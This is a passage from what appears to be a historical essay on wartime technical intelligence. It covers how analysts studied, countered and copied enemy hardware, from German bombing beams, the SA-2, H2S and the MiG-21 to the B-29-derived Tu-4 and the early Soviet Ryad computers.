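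The Bromide jammer was probably on the right radio frequency, but its signal carried the wrong audible note. A transmitter produces a note by varying, or modulating, its signal at that pitch. X-Gerät used 2,000 hertz and Bromide used 1,500, and filters in the German receivers were good enough to separate them.

Accounts of the mistake differ. According to Odarenko, the British measured the note wrongly when they intercepted the beams. Price writes that they knew too little about X-Gerät when they designed Bromide and gave it the note that Knickebein used. Hackaday's *Beeping the Enemy into Submission* (2018) adds that the British considered the error irrelevant when they learned of it. That is hard to reconcile with Price's account, in which officers discovered the error by examining a captured receiver after the raid and had the jammers modified at top priority. Odarenko also says that the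 British discovered it only by analysing equipment from a crashed aircraft, so both accounts imply that they needed hardware to correct what they had got wrong from the signals.

Jamming on the right note might not have saved Coventry. Jones's lecture describes X-Gerät as finally countered in January 1941, and Price wrote along those lines until he attended a reunion of Kampfgruppe 100. None of the half-dozen radio operators he questioned there remembered hearing the British dashes. Hubert Langerfeld, who had been responsible for setting up the beams, told him that the Germans switched on decoy beams early and usually turned on the real ones only a few minutes before the first bombers arrived. Veterans' memories are weak evidence after so long, but Price then checked the unit's wartime raid reports, which recorded effective jamming only four times, once in December 1940, once in March 1941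 and twice in May 1941.

Coventry also had weak gun defences and many old timbered buildings, and the night was very clear with a full moon. Airmen who flew in the main force doubted that they had needed Kampfgruppe 100 to find the city. The wrong note explains why the jammer failed that night, but the city would probably have burned even if the jammer had worked. British intelligence saw that later raids did less concentrated damage and credited the corrected jammers, but poorer weather and less flammable targets would have had much the same effect.

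The analysts also overestimated the German system. Decrypted messages gave the angles of the X-Gerät beams to within five seconds of arc, which is less than 13 feet at 100 miles. This was how finely the Germans aimed the beams, but the bombing was far less accurate.

The British did better against the next system, Y-Gerät, because they had an early description of part of it. In November 1939 their naval attaché in Oslo had received an anonymous report on German weapons, which mentioned experiments with a new way to measure an aircraft's distance. A ground station sent a signal, the aircraft sent it back, and the delay gave the range. Jones guessed that Y-Gerät would work like this. He said that his group had several months' warning, and that the Germans found the system jammed the first time they relied on it to mark a target.

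### A missile radar reconstructed from photographs

In 1955 American analysts worked out the principle of a Soviet missile-guidance radar mainly from photographs of its antennas, according to *The Yo-Yo Story*, a CIA case history by Ahern. In the autumn of 1954 British and American observers had noticed strange rotating objects near new road networks around Moscow. One observer took them for ventilators flapping in the wind. Another saw them from a passing aircraft and described a pair of wobbling yo-yos. British experts suggested the device might be a rock crusher.

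In August 1955 the CIA received good photographs of two assemblies, each made of two triangles with their corners cut off, arranged like a Star of David. One stood vertically and the other leaned at 45 degrees. Nobody had yet seen a missile at the sites, but the analysts assumed that the device guided missiles and asked how an object of that shape could do so.

Only the straight edges of the triangles pointed towards approaching aircraft. Each edge was about 20 feet long and 8 inches wide. An antenna's beam is narrow along its long dimension and broad along its short one, so these edges would produce flat, fan-shaped beams about thirty times as broad one way as the other. Each turn of an assembly would sweep six of these beams across the sky. One assembly would find an aircraft's bearing and the other its elevation. Because the radar never stopped sweeping to follow one target, it could track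 several at once, a method called track-while-scan, if it had some form of memory to connect successive sightings.

The analysts then filled in the design by weighing about two dozen technical factors against one another. They asked specialists whether Soviet industry could make the components, and they tested alternative explanations, such as that the device only lit up targets for missiles to home on. The two assemblies at every site counted against that explanation, because one would have been enough to light up targets.

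All this took about three weeks, but many American specialists did not believe the result. A year later Christian Sorge, a German engineer who had worked on the system in the Soviet Union, came home and sketched the same triangles during a routine interview. He confirmed 25 or 30 of the analysts' deductions. American engineers had already begun building a working mock-up, which they tested in 1958. It resisted jamming better than they had expected, but chaff (strips of reflecting foil) could still confuse it. Testing what would work against the radar took much longer than explaining it, about three years, and by then the Americans' information on its internal workings was at least five years old.

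Ahern thinks the method succeeded largely because the radar was so unlike anything earlier. Analysts would have learned much less from an ordinary dish antenna. Other American work on Soviet rockets went worse. Wonus writes in *The Case of the SS-6* that the Soviet Union's display of the rocket at the 1967 Paris Air Show exposed many weaknesses in how American analysts had evaluated it.

### Countering the SA-2 without a complete one

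The SA-2 missile, which North Vietnam used against American aircraft, also depended on a track-while-scan radar, known in the West as Fan Song. Nalty's *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam* explains how the system worked. Fan Song followed both the target and the missile, which carried a radio beacon so the radar could find it. A ground computer calculated where the two should meet, and a transmitter sent the missile steering commands. A proximity fuze, which sensed the aircraft by radar, set off the warhead.

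A CIA digest from June 1965, posted by the National Security Archive, distinguished five models of the Fan Song radar. Three were essentially alike and the other two differed significantly. As far as the Archive can tell, the United States did not yet have any part of the system. Much of what it knew came from intercepted signals. In *Engineering in the CIA*, Poteat describes a cargo aircraft with hidden antennas that flew along the air corridors to Berlin. By comparing a Fan Song signal that reached the aircraft directly with its reflection from the ground, his team calculated the width of the area the radar scanned.

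Poteat's team also found a way to test the radars, in a project called Palladium. They received a Soviet radar's signal, delayed it and sent it back, so that its operators saw an aircraft that did not exist. They could make it appear to fly at any speed by changing the delay. During the Cuban missile crisis, they sent one of these false aircraft towards Havana while a submarine released metal spheres of different sizes into its path. NSA linguists listened to the operators' reports, and the smallest sphere the operators mentioned showed how small an aircraft the SA-2's radar could detect. This gave the analysts something close to black-box access, since they could choose the radar's inputs and learn how its crew responded.

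On 24 July 1965 an SA-2 shot down an American Phantom over North Vietnam and damaged three others. Pilots could exploit the system's weaknesses without knowing how its circuits worked. Its Fan Song radar doubled its pulse rate 30 to 40 seconds before a launch, and the guidance signal began no later than four seconds after the launch. A receiver in the cockpit could detect both, and the pilot could then make a diving or climbing turn that the missile could not follow. He could also fly below 3,000 feet, where the radar could not track a fast aircraft, but this put him within range of guns, which caused 90 per cent of American losses between March and December 1965.

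The fuze was harder to study because its signal was weak and the Americans needed a live missile to record it, so the US Air Force sent drones to be shot at. Flights on 20 October and 6 November 1965 picked up some of the system's signals but not the fuze's, according to The National Interest's *In 1966, U.S. Air Force Drones Tricked North Vietnamese Missileers*. The drones' manufacturer found that their electronics were overheating and modified the last one, which flew on 13 February 1966 with a reflector to make it easier to detect. HistoryNet reports that the drone programme recovered the fuze's frequency and operating characteristics, and that American engineers soon used this information to develop warning equipment and countermeasures.

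The National Security Archive's summaries of declassified memoranda show that American knowledge of the missile system still had gaps while American losses were falling. One memorandum gave very high priority to getting more data, especially on Fan Song. The CIA then obtained some of the missile's guidance antennas, but studying them did not fill all the gaps, and another memorandum listed the major components that the CIA still needed.

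Israel captured SA-2 equipment in the Six-Day War of June 1967, but American specialists at first saw only less important items. When they reached the SA-2 components, the radar and computer vans were too badly damaged to study. About two years after the first loss to an SA-2 over North Vietnam, American crews were still facing the system, and the specialists had not been able to study its computer.

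The North Vietnamese changed their methods too. They learned to track aircraft with other radars and switch on Fan Song only when the target was in range, already at the higher pulse rate, so American crews no longer heard the rate double. In 1968 they introduced an optical sight that was immune to jamming. Even so, a report on North Vietnam's missile units in the CIA's files (1973) blamed their difficulties on a lack of anti-jamming equipment and a poor ability to hit aircraft that took evasive action, both of which the Americans had been exploiting.

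### The SA-6 in 1973 and 1982

In October 1973 Israel lost many aircraft to a newer Soviet missile, the SA-6, which DefStrat describes as largely unknown at the time. According to a history on the flight-simulation site SimHQ, Israel's countermeasures did not work because Israel had designed them for the SA-2 and SA-3, which took commands from the ground throughout their flight. In the last part of its flight the SA-6 homed on radio energy reflected from the aircraft, and its radar used a much wider range of frequencies. The batteries could also move quickly, and according to Weapons and Warfare they had often left by the time aircraft equipped to attack them arrived.

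In June 1982, nearly nine years after the 1973 war, the Israeli air force destroyed 19 missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley without losing an aircraft. Israel attacked then because it was invading Lebanon, and it may have been ready much earlier, so the interval is a poor measure of how long it needed to understand the SA-6. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* credits the result to real-time intelligence and careful use of the defences' weaknesses. Israel needed real-time intelligence because the batteries moved, and providing it takes equipment and practised crews as well as knowledge of the missile. This suggests that Israel spent more of the interval building a response than analysing the missile, but there is no firm date for the end of the analysis.

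### What a countermeasure has to get right

A countermeasure can work without a full understanding of the weapon because it only has to defeat one part of it. Soohoo's *An Elint Vigil, Unmanned* names the fuze and the beacon as the main targets in the SA-2. Engineers who know the fuze's signal can set off the warhead at a harmless distance. If they jam the beacon, the ground computer loses the missile's position and steers it wrongly. But the countermeasure fails if its designers are wrong about the part they target, as the British were in 1940 about the audio note of a German bombing beam.

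Soohoo was trying to avoid this kind of mistake with the newest SA-2, which the Soviet bloc had not sent to Vietnam and rarely fired. Crews tested each missile's electronics about once every six months, and a little of the signal leaked out for a few seconds. He proposed leaving an automatic receiver running nearby to catch it. In his sample calculation, a fuze signal from 12 miles away would be about 25 times stronger than the receiver needed.

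The receiver still needed a description of what to look for. Soohoo expected the fuze to transmit at 3.6 to 3.8 gigahertz or at about 9, but his description allowed for anything from 3.2 to 4 or from 7.5 to 10.5. He also treated all three possible types of signal as equally likely. He could have used American practice and intelligence on older Soviet fuzes to narrow them down, but he warned that Soviet designers often did things differently. The broad description made the receiver less likely to miss the fuze, but more likely to record noise or another radar by mistake.

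## Taking apart and operating captured hardware

Soohoo's receiver had to search two wide bands of frequencies because nobody in the West had a fuze from the newest SA-2. Engineers with the fuze on a bench could have measured its frequency. Many questions become easy once analysts have the machine, but some remain hard. Analysts also learn different things by taking a machine apart than by running it.

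### The mine at Shoeburyness

In the autumn of 1939, German mines began sinking ships off the British coast without touching them. The mines lay on the seabed, so ordinary minesweepers, which cut the mooring cables of floating mines, could not clear them. The Admiralty suspected a magnetic trigger but had no conclusive proof, according to *Fighting the Secret Weapons*. At about 10 p.m. on 22 November, sentries at Shoeburyness, on the Thames Estuary, saw a German aircraft drop something into shallow water. They thought it was a parachutist and waded out until the tide forced them back.

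According to *"De-Gaussing" Ships in New Zealand*, an August 1940 article held by the National Library of New Zealand, gunners fired a few shots at the mine, luckily without effect. Before dawn, Lieutenant-Commander John Ouvry arrived with a party from HMS Vernon, the navy's mine and torpedo school. They tied the mine down and took paper rubbings of its outer fittings so that a workshop could make tools of non-magnetic metal to fit them. Ouvry disarmed the mine that afternoon, at the next low tide. Scientists at Portsmouth took about a day to work out how the trigger operated.

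The trigger was a magnetic needle that a 1940 newspaper on Papers Past described as balanced like a see-saw. Because it tipped up and down, it responded to the vertical part of the magnetic field. A steel ship picks up magnetism from the earth, and in northern waters it usually strengthens the downward field beneath its hull. When the field changed enough, the needle tipped, closed an electrical contact and fired the charge.

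The British were not behind in magnetic mines. They had laid them in the First World War and had a new one ready in 1939. According to The Engineer's *November 1945*, their designers chose to use the horizontal part of a ship's magnetic field because it was stronger. Trench Art's *How Britain Beat Germany’s Magnetic Sea Mines* describes the British trigger as a coil on a rod, in which a changing field induced a current. But if the British had assumed that the Germans had made the same choices, they would have protected ships against the wrong kind of mine. They learned from the German specimen which part of the field set it off, in which direction, and how strong the field had to be.

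These facts let the British work out how to protect their ships. An electric cable wound round the hull, carrying the right current, produces a magnetic field that opposes the ship's. Suppose a ship adds 50 units to the field at the depth of the mine, and the mine fires at 20. The cable then has to cancel more than 30 units. The British called this degaussing, and they could start quickly because they had been studying the magnetism of ships since they began to rearm in the mid-1930s. They also built sweeps, in which ships towed long floating cables and sent pulses of current through them to set off mines at a safe distance. According to Vernon Link, the navy had been testing magnetic sweeping in August 1939, although that year's budget had cut the money for a ship to destroy such mines. Equipping the fleet therefore took months, even though the British had explained the trigger in a day.

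### A radar the Germans could not make

In February 1943 German engineers got hold of H2S, a British radar that depended on a component they could not make. H2S swept a beam over the ground beneath a bomber and drew a rough map on a screen. It worked at a wavelength of about 9 centimetres, whereas Germany's main gun-laying radar, Würzburg, used about 54. The width of a radar beam in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. An antenna 90 centimetres across therefore gives a beam about 6 degrees wide at a wavelength of 9 centimetres but about 34 degrees wide at 54, far too broad to pick out a town or a river.

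H2S got its power at this wavelength from a cavity magnetron, which John Randall and Harry Boot had developed in Britain in 1940. The magnetron is a copper block with a ring of hollow chambers around a hot central electrode. A magnet bends the path of electrons leaving the electrode so they sweep past the mouths of the chambers and set up electrical oscillations inside, much as blowing across the top of a bottle produces a note. The size of the chambers determines the frequency.

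German engineers had experimented with short waves before the war, but their magnetrons were of another type, unstable and too weak for radar. *Naxos, the History of a German Mobile Radar Direction Finder 1943-1945* (Bauer, 2004) recounts that they then stopped trying. Wilhelm Runge, head of radar development at Telefunken, the leading German electronics firm, thought targets would reflect such narrow beams away like a mirror and return too little energy to detect. Hitler had also ordered an end to projects that could not reach the front within six months. The centimetre-wave laboratory closed in November 1942. The air ministry refused an appeal to reopen it and on 15 January 1943 declared the decision irrevocable.

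On 3 February a British Stirling bomber carrying H2S crashed near Rotterdam. Nineteen days later a committee with wide powers, led by Leo Brandt of Telefunken, met in Berlin to organise the response. Bauer (2009), in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology*, follows its minutes meeting by meeting, so we can date what the Germans achieved.

| Result | Date | Time since the crash |
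| --- | --- | --- |
| A German magnetron to compare with the British one | 17 March 1943 | 6 weeks |
| Five early Naxos detectors with the navy, probably for trials | 19 May 1943 | 15 weeks |
| A rebuilt H2S, mostly of British parts, working on a tower and in the air | 22 June 1943 | 20 weeks |
| First test flight of Naxos-Z, the detector for night fighters | 11 September 1943 | 7 months |
| Flight results from Berlin A, Germany's own version of the radar | 25 February 1944 | nearly 13 months |
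| About 35 Berlin A sets delivered | 1 July 1944 | 17 months |

Most of these are dates of meetings, so the work itself was finished somewhat earlier.

The Germans understood the magnetron quickly. An engineer can measure its chambers directly. Bauer infers from the minutes of 17 March that Karl Steimel, who ran Telefunken's valve laboratory, had already made and tested a complete copy. Bernard Lovell, who led the development of H2S, recalled on Web of Stories that a Telefunken engineer who had collected the wreckage later told him "we knew about the Magnetron". Lovell was recalling a dinner conversation many years after the war, but his account fits the speed of the work. The Germans knew the general idea but lacked a design that gave enough power.

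The rest of the set took longer because the crash had damaged it. By 8 April the engineers had most of the circuit diagrams, but the display was so badly smashed that they had to redesign it in a simpler form. Prisoners confirmed that the British used the radar mainly for navigation. By June the committee had learned from a better-preserved set that one of the valves was a klystron, a different kind of microwave tube, which the Germans then struggled to replace.

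### Why the detector came before the radar

The German detector Naxos only had to pick up H2S transmissions and show their direction, so it needed no magnetron. A radar echo has to travel to the target and back, so it weakens with the fourth power of the distance, while a one-way signal weakens with the square. If a bomber moves twice as far away, a receiver on the ground gets a quarter of the signal, but a radar gets only a sixteenth of the echo. Naxos could therefore detect bombers from a long way off even with a crude receiver.

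The Naxos receiver had two short plastic rods as an antenna, a crystal diode that turned the H2S radar's pulses into a low-frequency signal, and an amplifier that raised the signal's voltage about a million times. The engineers could convert amplifiers from obsolete identification equipment that the air force already had. They did not tune the receiver to one frequency, so it would still work if the British shifted theirs a little. The antenna turned about 1,300 times a minute to catch several pulses each time the H2S beam swept past. Naxos showed the direction of a bomber but not its distance. By October 1943, a set on Telefunken's test tower was finding the direction of bombers 180 to 200 kilometres away.

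By the end of July 1944 the Luftwaffe had fitted 282 of the main night-fighter versions of Naxos, according to the incomplete production records that Bauer uses. On 22 July the British chief signals officer recommended that bombers keep H2S switched off until they were within 40 miles of enemy territory. The British were also worried about other equipment that gave their bombers away, so Naxos was not the only reason, but it helped to limit their use of their own radar.

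Germany's own radar needed all the components that Naxos could do without. The committee began with close copies of H2S, first six and later twenty, because genuine British parts would fit them and it thought a new design would take at least a year. In test flights, the first set had a range of only about six kilometres, when it should have reached at least twenty, and its high-voltage parts sparked in the thin air. By October another copy had a range of 60 to 70 kilometres.

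There were never enough magnetrons. In June 1943 Telefunken and Sanitas, a maker of X-ray equipment, together produced five or six a week. By the end of July Sanitas was making ten a week, but bombs destroyed the part of its factory that made them soon after the meeting of 2 September. Telefunken took over production at no more than five a month, far below the December target of 100 a month. The committee told everyone to stop unnecessary tests to save magnetrons.

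Bauer argues that bombing and a shortage of engineers held the Germans back, rather than any lack of ability. The record supports him in that the Germans understood the technology. But production was already small before the bombing. The Germans were short of magnetrons, and they also lacked good magnets, reliable diodes, long-lasting screens and instruments for measuring at these frequencies. In October 1943 they had only two generators for testing the sensitivity of receivers. Germany had closed its laboratory two months before the crash and had to build a small industry as well as a radar, which would have been slow even in peacetime.

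Berlin A was a good design. It was half the size of H2S, weighed 60 per cent less, and did as well as the copies in test flights. Bauer believes that Germany built about 500 and had perhaps 100 in operation at the end of the war. *meddo bericht*, from his own foundation, the Centre for German Communication and related technology, reports that the armed services had accepted about 150, counting other radars that used the same parts. Berlin A came too late to matter much, because the Luftwaffe had few bombers left to guide by the autumn of 1944 and the night-fighter version entered service in the last days of the war.

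This is the clearest case in the record of analysts studying technology more advanced than their own. They still had Telefunken, trained physicists and a large radar industry, so we cannot infer from it how a country without those would have managed. They took weeks to explain the magnetron, months to build a device that exploited its emissions, and more than a year to deliver their own radar in small numbers.

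### The MiG-25 in Japan

On 6 September 1976, the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko landed a MiG-25 at Hakodate in northern Japan and asked for asylum. Western analysts knew from record flights that the aircraft was extremely fast, and many had thought it was also an agile fighter with modern electronics. They now had one to examine, but the Soviet Union was demanding its immediate return.

The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Japan* (1976), a folder of declassified papers, includes the first Defense Intelligence Agency report on the MiG-25. Japanese specialists examined the aircraft first, and an eleven-man American team joined them on 19 September. The Americans took metal samples, X-rays and clay impressions, measured the airframe, and planned to record the sound of the engines. They finished the first stage of the work, at Hakodate, on 22 September, sixteen days after the landing. A transport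 aircraft was to carry the MiG-25 to Hyakuri air base on 24 September. According to a later paper from the library, teams there were working round the clock by 30 September, with an engine test planned for 2 October and the aircraft's return for the middle of the month. Some questions, according to the paper, would go unanswered because they needed detailed laboratory work.

The team found that the radar used ordinary vacuum tubes, showed no sign of miniaturisation, and could not distinguish aircraft flying below it from the ground. The wing's main structure was welded steel. The designers had tried to save weight but had left rough fastenings on the surface, which added drag. Japanese experts told the Associated Press that the aircraft was a "flying tank", made to intercept bombers at high altitude rather than to dogfight.

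According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spying on the MiGs* (2011), former CIA officer Robert Clark said that the MiG-25 proved "substantially less spectacular" than the intelligence estimates had described. Yet in a summary written at the time, the Defense Intelligence Agency said that the analysis generally confirmed earlier American assessments. Both may be right about different aspects of the aircraft. The agency had estimated its top speed at high altitude at Mach 2.8 with missiles and Mach 3 without, and Belenko gave almost the same figures. The aircraft fell short of expectations in its electronics and general sophistication.

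The agency had made its largest reported error in the other direction, estimating a maximum speed of 540 knots at sea level when Belenko said it was 640. Analysts had worked out the aerodynamics from photographs of a reconnaissance version in East Germany, and they found no obvious change of shape in the interceptor. They could not tell from photographs how much of the skin was steel. The agency thought the steel, which had made the aircraft look primitive, probably explained the extra speed, because a stronger skin can withstand the higher air pressure at low altitude.

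Other teams had even less time. The CIA officers who examined the touring Soviet Lunik spacecraft had one night to open the crate, photograph the contents, copy the markings and put everything back. This happened in Mexico, according to Dino Brugioni, a former photo-interpreter cited by the National Security Archive. Denmark gave British and American specialists five days with a Polish MiG-15 that had landed there, and did not let anyone fly it. In so little time, a team can record what a machine is made of and who made it, but must leave most questions about performance for later.

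### The Akutan Zero

In 1942 American pilots badly wanted to know how to fight the Zero, a Japanese naval fighter that could climb and turn better than their own. On 4 June the pilot of a Zero damaged in a raid on the Aleutian Islands tried to land on Akutan Island, but mistook a bog for firm ground. The aircraft flipped over, killing him, but suffered little damage. An American patrol aircraft spotted it on 10 July. The US Navy shipped it to San Diego, repaired it and flew it on 20 September, ten weeks after the discovery.

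The test pilot, Eddie Sanders, had made 24 flights by mid-October. On the first, he found that the roll controls became very stiff above about 200 knots and that the aircraft rolled more slowly to the right than to the left. The engine also cut out when he pushed the nose down sharply, because the carburettor stopped feeding it fuel. An American pilot with a Zero behind him did not need to understand the carburettor to use these findings. He could dive steeply and then roll to the right at high speed, and the Zero would have trouble following.

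Historians disagree about how much the tests changed. Masatake Okumiya, a Japanese naval officer, later ranked the loss of this one aircraft with the defeat at Midway. The prototype of the Grumman Hellcat, the American fighter that later outclassed the Zero, first flew on 26 June, two weeks before anyone found the wreck, so the captured aircraft cannot have inspired the Hellcat in the way popular accounts usually claim. The historian John Lundstrom argues that navy pilots had already developed tactics that worked. One of these, a weaving manoeuvre in which two fighters protect each other, was first tested in combat at Midway in early June. The tests most likely gave pilots firmer reasons for tactics they were starting to use and added a useful escape manoeuvre.

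### Flying a borrowed MiG-21

The Americans' chance to test a MiG-21 is better documented. An Iraqi pilot flew one to Israel on 16 August 1966, in a defection that Israeli intelligence had arranged. Israel tested the aircraft and then lent it to the United States from 23 January to 8 April 1968, according to Richelson's *Area 51, Secret Aircraft and Soviet MiGs* (2013). In return, Israel began to receive American F-4 Phantoms, according to the National Archives' *Throw a Nickel on the Grass and Have a Doughnut*. The Americans flew the MiG 102 times on 40 days over Groom Lake in Nevada, in a project code-named HAVE DOUGHNUT.

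By November 1965 the Americans had obtained and translated a 265-page Soviet manual on flying the MiG-21 and using it in combat. But the manual was written for Soviet pilots and could not show how American aircraft would perform against the MiG. The HAVE DOUGHNUT testers therefore set out to try existing American manoeuvres against the MiG, find its strengths and limits in combat, improve the tactics, and evaluate the design. They added American instruments and cameras to the cockpit and flew mock combat against most of the aircraft types that might meet the MiG over Vietnam.

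They came to respect it. It was small and hard to see, and it could enter a tighter turn than the main American fighters. It was also very dependable. The ground crew could often get it ready to fly again in half an hour. In the whole period they changed only the tyres, brakes and an oil filter, and fixed three minor electrical faults.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Have Doughnut* (2010) describes the MiG's weaknesses. Below 15,000 feet, it shook so violently as it approached Mach 0.98, or 685 miles per hour, that it could not go supersonic. The engine took 14 seconds to go from idle to full power without the afterburner. The MiG lost a lot of speed in hard turns, and its gunsight became useless in turns above three g. The pilot could not see into a cone of about 50 degrees behind him.

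The testers turned these findings into advice for each type of American aircraft. An F-4 pilot should keep his speed up, avoid a prolonged turning fight, use climbs and dives, and attack from the blind area behind the MiG. Below 15,000 feet he could control the fight because he could fly faster than the MiG. An F-104 pilot should make a single fast pass and, if that went badly, get below 15,000 feet and accelerate beyond Mach 0.98, according to The Aviationist's *Declassified documents of MiG fighter jets testing activity at Area 51* (2013). Pilots of the F-105, F-100 and F-111 should not manoeuvre against the MiG at all.

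It is hard to tell how much this helped in Vietnam. In the late 1960s MiG-21s shot down more F-4s and F-105s than they lost to American aircraft. The US Air Force ended the war with about two victories for each loss to MiGs of all types, and its last victory, on 8 January 1973, came from the kind of attack the testers had recommended. But in 80 per cent of North Vietnam's successes the victims did not know they were under attack, so no advice about turning or climbing could have saved them. American radar coverage of North Vietnam had also improved. The test pilots concluded that existing American training and procedures were still sound, so the tests may have helped most by showing pilots which of their habits to trust.

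The following year the Air Force flew two MiG-17s in the same way, Richelson reports. One, under the name HAVE DRILL, made 172 flights over 55 days from 17 February 1969. Its backup, HAVE FERRY, made 52 flights over 20 days. From 1977 the Air Force also used Soviet fighters to train ordinary pilots, in a programme called Constant Peg. Merrill McPeak, a former Air Force chief of staff, recalled that the MiG's first turn was astonishing, but that an American who survived it and climbed would soon find his opponent out of energy.

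### What flying reveals and what taking apart reveals

A flight test measures how all the parts of an aircraft behave together under load, which is very hard to work out from the parts alone. An engineer could have examined the MiG-21's airframe for weeks without learning that it would shake near Mach 0.98 at low altitude. Pilots can also use the results immediately. But a test pilot learns only how the version he has behaves in the conditions he tries, and every flight risks what may be the only specimen.

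Taking a machine apart shows what it is made of and how its makers built it, and sometimes why it performs as it does, as with the steel in the MiG-25. It does not always show what the parts are for. The Americans reported that they understood the structure of the MiG-25's radar antenna well, but they could not readily tell what each of its fifteen separate inputs did, and nobody had reported seeing the radar operate.

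Both methods depend on which specimen the analysts get. In February 1942 British commandos raided Bruneval, on the French coast, and brought back the main parts of a Würzburg radar. The set was a first-generation model from about 1940 and already obsolete, as the investigators suspected. Their report shows that they failed to understand quite a lot of it. The Germans, who knew exactly what they had lost, began making the frequencies of all their radars variable.

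In the spring of 1944, the German radar committee found a way to combine taking sets apart with operating them. Its engineers had restored an almost undamaged H2S from a bomber that had crashed near Wiesbaden, and in flight it gave far better pictures than the sets they had recovered earlier. They did not know why, though they suspected the antenna. One member suggested swapping its modules with those of an older set, one at a time, to see which made the difference. By the end of May, the engineers had improved one of their own copies so much that they considered it as good as the British set.

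## Copying as a test of understanding

American exploitation teams studied foreign machines mainly to assess and counter them, according to the National Security Archive. The Soviet Union often wanted working copies, which was a harder test for its engineers. The parts of a copy have to work together, and a factory has to be able to make them repeatedly, which the Germans struggled to do with the British magnetron radar.

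Engineers can still pass this test without understanding the design. If an engineer copies a four-millimetre bracket in the same metal and to the same thickness, it will hold, whether the original designer chose four millimetres for strength, to stop a vibration, or because no other thickness was in stock. The engineer gets into difficulty when he has to change something. If he can get only a weaker metal, he must find out what load the bracket carries before choosing a new thickness. Without understanding the design, he also can't tell a mistake in the original from a clever feature, or notice a flaw the other side planted for him to copy. The places where a copy departs from the original are therefore the best evidence of what the copyists understood.

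### The Tu-4

On 29 July 1944 an American B-29 bomber named Ramp Tramp made an emergency landing at Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan and did not want to provoke it, interned the crew and kept the aircraft. Two more B-29s landed there later in the year and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet air force had about 32 serviceable four-engined bombers, all of an outdated type, and Washington had refused its requests for B-29s.

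Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* tells what happened next, largely from the recollections of Leonid Kerber, a radio specialist who worked on the copy. A navy test pilot, Semyon Reidel, went through the aircraft with a group of technicians and an English dictionary, relabelling every switch. They also had several American manuals found on board. Reidel flew Ramp Tramp on 9 January 1945. The navy reported to Moscow that the bomber's pressurised cabins, remote-controlled guns, supercharged engines and electronics were beyond what Soviet industry could make.

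On 22 June 1945 the Soviet government started a programme to make an exact copy within two years. Andrei Tupolev, the designer in charge, had been working on a bomber of his own and thought it foolish to copy the American one. But Stalin had a sound reason for insisting, because changing one part would force changes to the parts around it, and each of those would cause delay. As long as the engineers changed nothing, they could rely on Boeing's solutions to thousands of problems they had not studied.

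Tupolev's teams took one B-29 apart, kept a second intact for reference and went on flying a third, Ramp Tramp. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, made 40,000 drawings and shared the work among some 900 factories and institutes. According to CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, people worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week, and finished the design in a year. They had reason to hurry, because Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police, was supervising the project and Tupolev had been in prison before.

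The Soviet engineers could not copy every part exactly. The B-29's aluminium skin, for example, was normally a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, and Soviet mills could not roll sheet to that size. Sheet of 1.5 millimetres would be 5 to 6 per cent weaker under a straight pull, and its stiffness in bending, which depends on the cube of thickness, would be about 16 per cent lower. Sheet of 1.8 millimetres would be stiff enough but would weigh 13 per cent more, and a bomber covered in it would lose range. Neither thickness suited the whole aircraft, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes how the engineers worked out the strength that each aluminium part needed and chose its thickness accordingly. The skin of the finished aircraft varied from 0.8 to 1.8 millimetres. Officials also lowered the safety margins that Soviet rules required, which spared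 the engineers further redesign. The Tu-4, as the Soviets called the copy, weighed only about one per cent more than the B-29.

The engineers had to find out what the American plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were made of before they could produce anything similar. They did not copy the engine, because Soviet factories had for years built other engines under licence from the firm that made it, and Arkadiy Shvetsov could offer a related 2,300-horsepower design. They replaced the machine guns with Soviet cannon. They did copy the system that aimed the guns remotely through analogue computers, which surprised Tupolev and alarmed Western observers. Soviet industry could not make the large tyres, so agents bought some in the West as war surplus.

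When the Soviets copied the B-29, they reproduced a repair patch on the fuselage and the exact colour of the interior paint. A popular story treats the patch as proof that they copied mindlessly, but Kerber explained that reproducing such details protected them from the police, who might otherwise have accused them of ignoring Stalin's order. It also gave Tupolev cover to change the things that mattered, including the skin. Someone who saw only the patch would conclude that the engineers understood nothing, but the skin suggests that they understood the structure very well.

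The first Tu-4 left the factory on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May, nearly 34 months after Ramp Tramp landed and 23 months after the order. On 3 August, three Tu-4s flew over a Moscow air show. Western observers at first took them for the interned B-29s, but then a passenger version followed, which no American factory had built. The new bombers' engines overheated, their propellers ran out of control and their landing gear jammed. Some of these faults came from the B-29's design. The director of the Tupolev Museum told an audience in 2001 that "our engines caught on fire as well as the American ones".

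The Tu-4 became fully operational in 1948 and 1949, four or five years after the B-29 first went into combat. The Soviet Union eventually built about 850, one of which dropped an atomic bomb in a test in October 1951. But a Tu-4 could reach New York or Chicago only on a one-way flight, and the loss of American B-29s over Korea soon showed that bombers of this type were obsolete. The lasting gain was that the factories learned to use new materials and to build complicated equipment to a higher standard.

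### A missile in the side of a fighter

On 24 September 1958, Taiwanese fighters shot down Chinese MiG-17s with the Sidewinder, a new American missile that homed in on engine heat. According to The War Zone's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait*, at least one Sidewinder hit a MiG without exploding, and the pilot flew home with it. The Soviet copy, the K-13, which NATO called Atoll, entered service about three years later, in 1961. China built its own version, the PL-2, under licence.

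The Sidewinder was much easier to copy than a bomber. A small team of US Navy engineers had designed it for simplicity and put the heat-seeking device in its nose, so it needed no complicated equipment on the aircraft that fired it. Nearly everything the Soviet engineers had to reproduce was therefore inside the missile they had recovered.

The first K-13s also had weaknesses similar to those of the early Sidewinder, which had a range of about three miles, needed a clear sky, and could hit only an aircraft that was flying away from it without manoeuvring. The copy gave Soviet and Chinese engineers a starting point for better missiles, but by the time it entered service the Sidewinder had been in production for about six years, and the Americans went on improving it.

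### Computers that arrived late

The Soviet effort to copy Western computers lasted much longer, and the CIA followed it closely. In 1969 the Soviet Union and its East European allies began developing a family of computers called Ryad, which followed the design of the IBM System/360, a highly successful American series first produced in 1964 and 1965. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, they chose this design to save time and money and to use the many programs already written for IBM machines. The first prototypes appeared in 1971.

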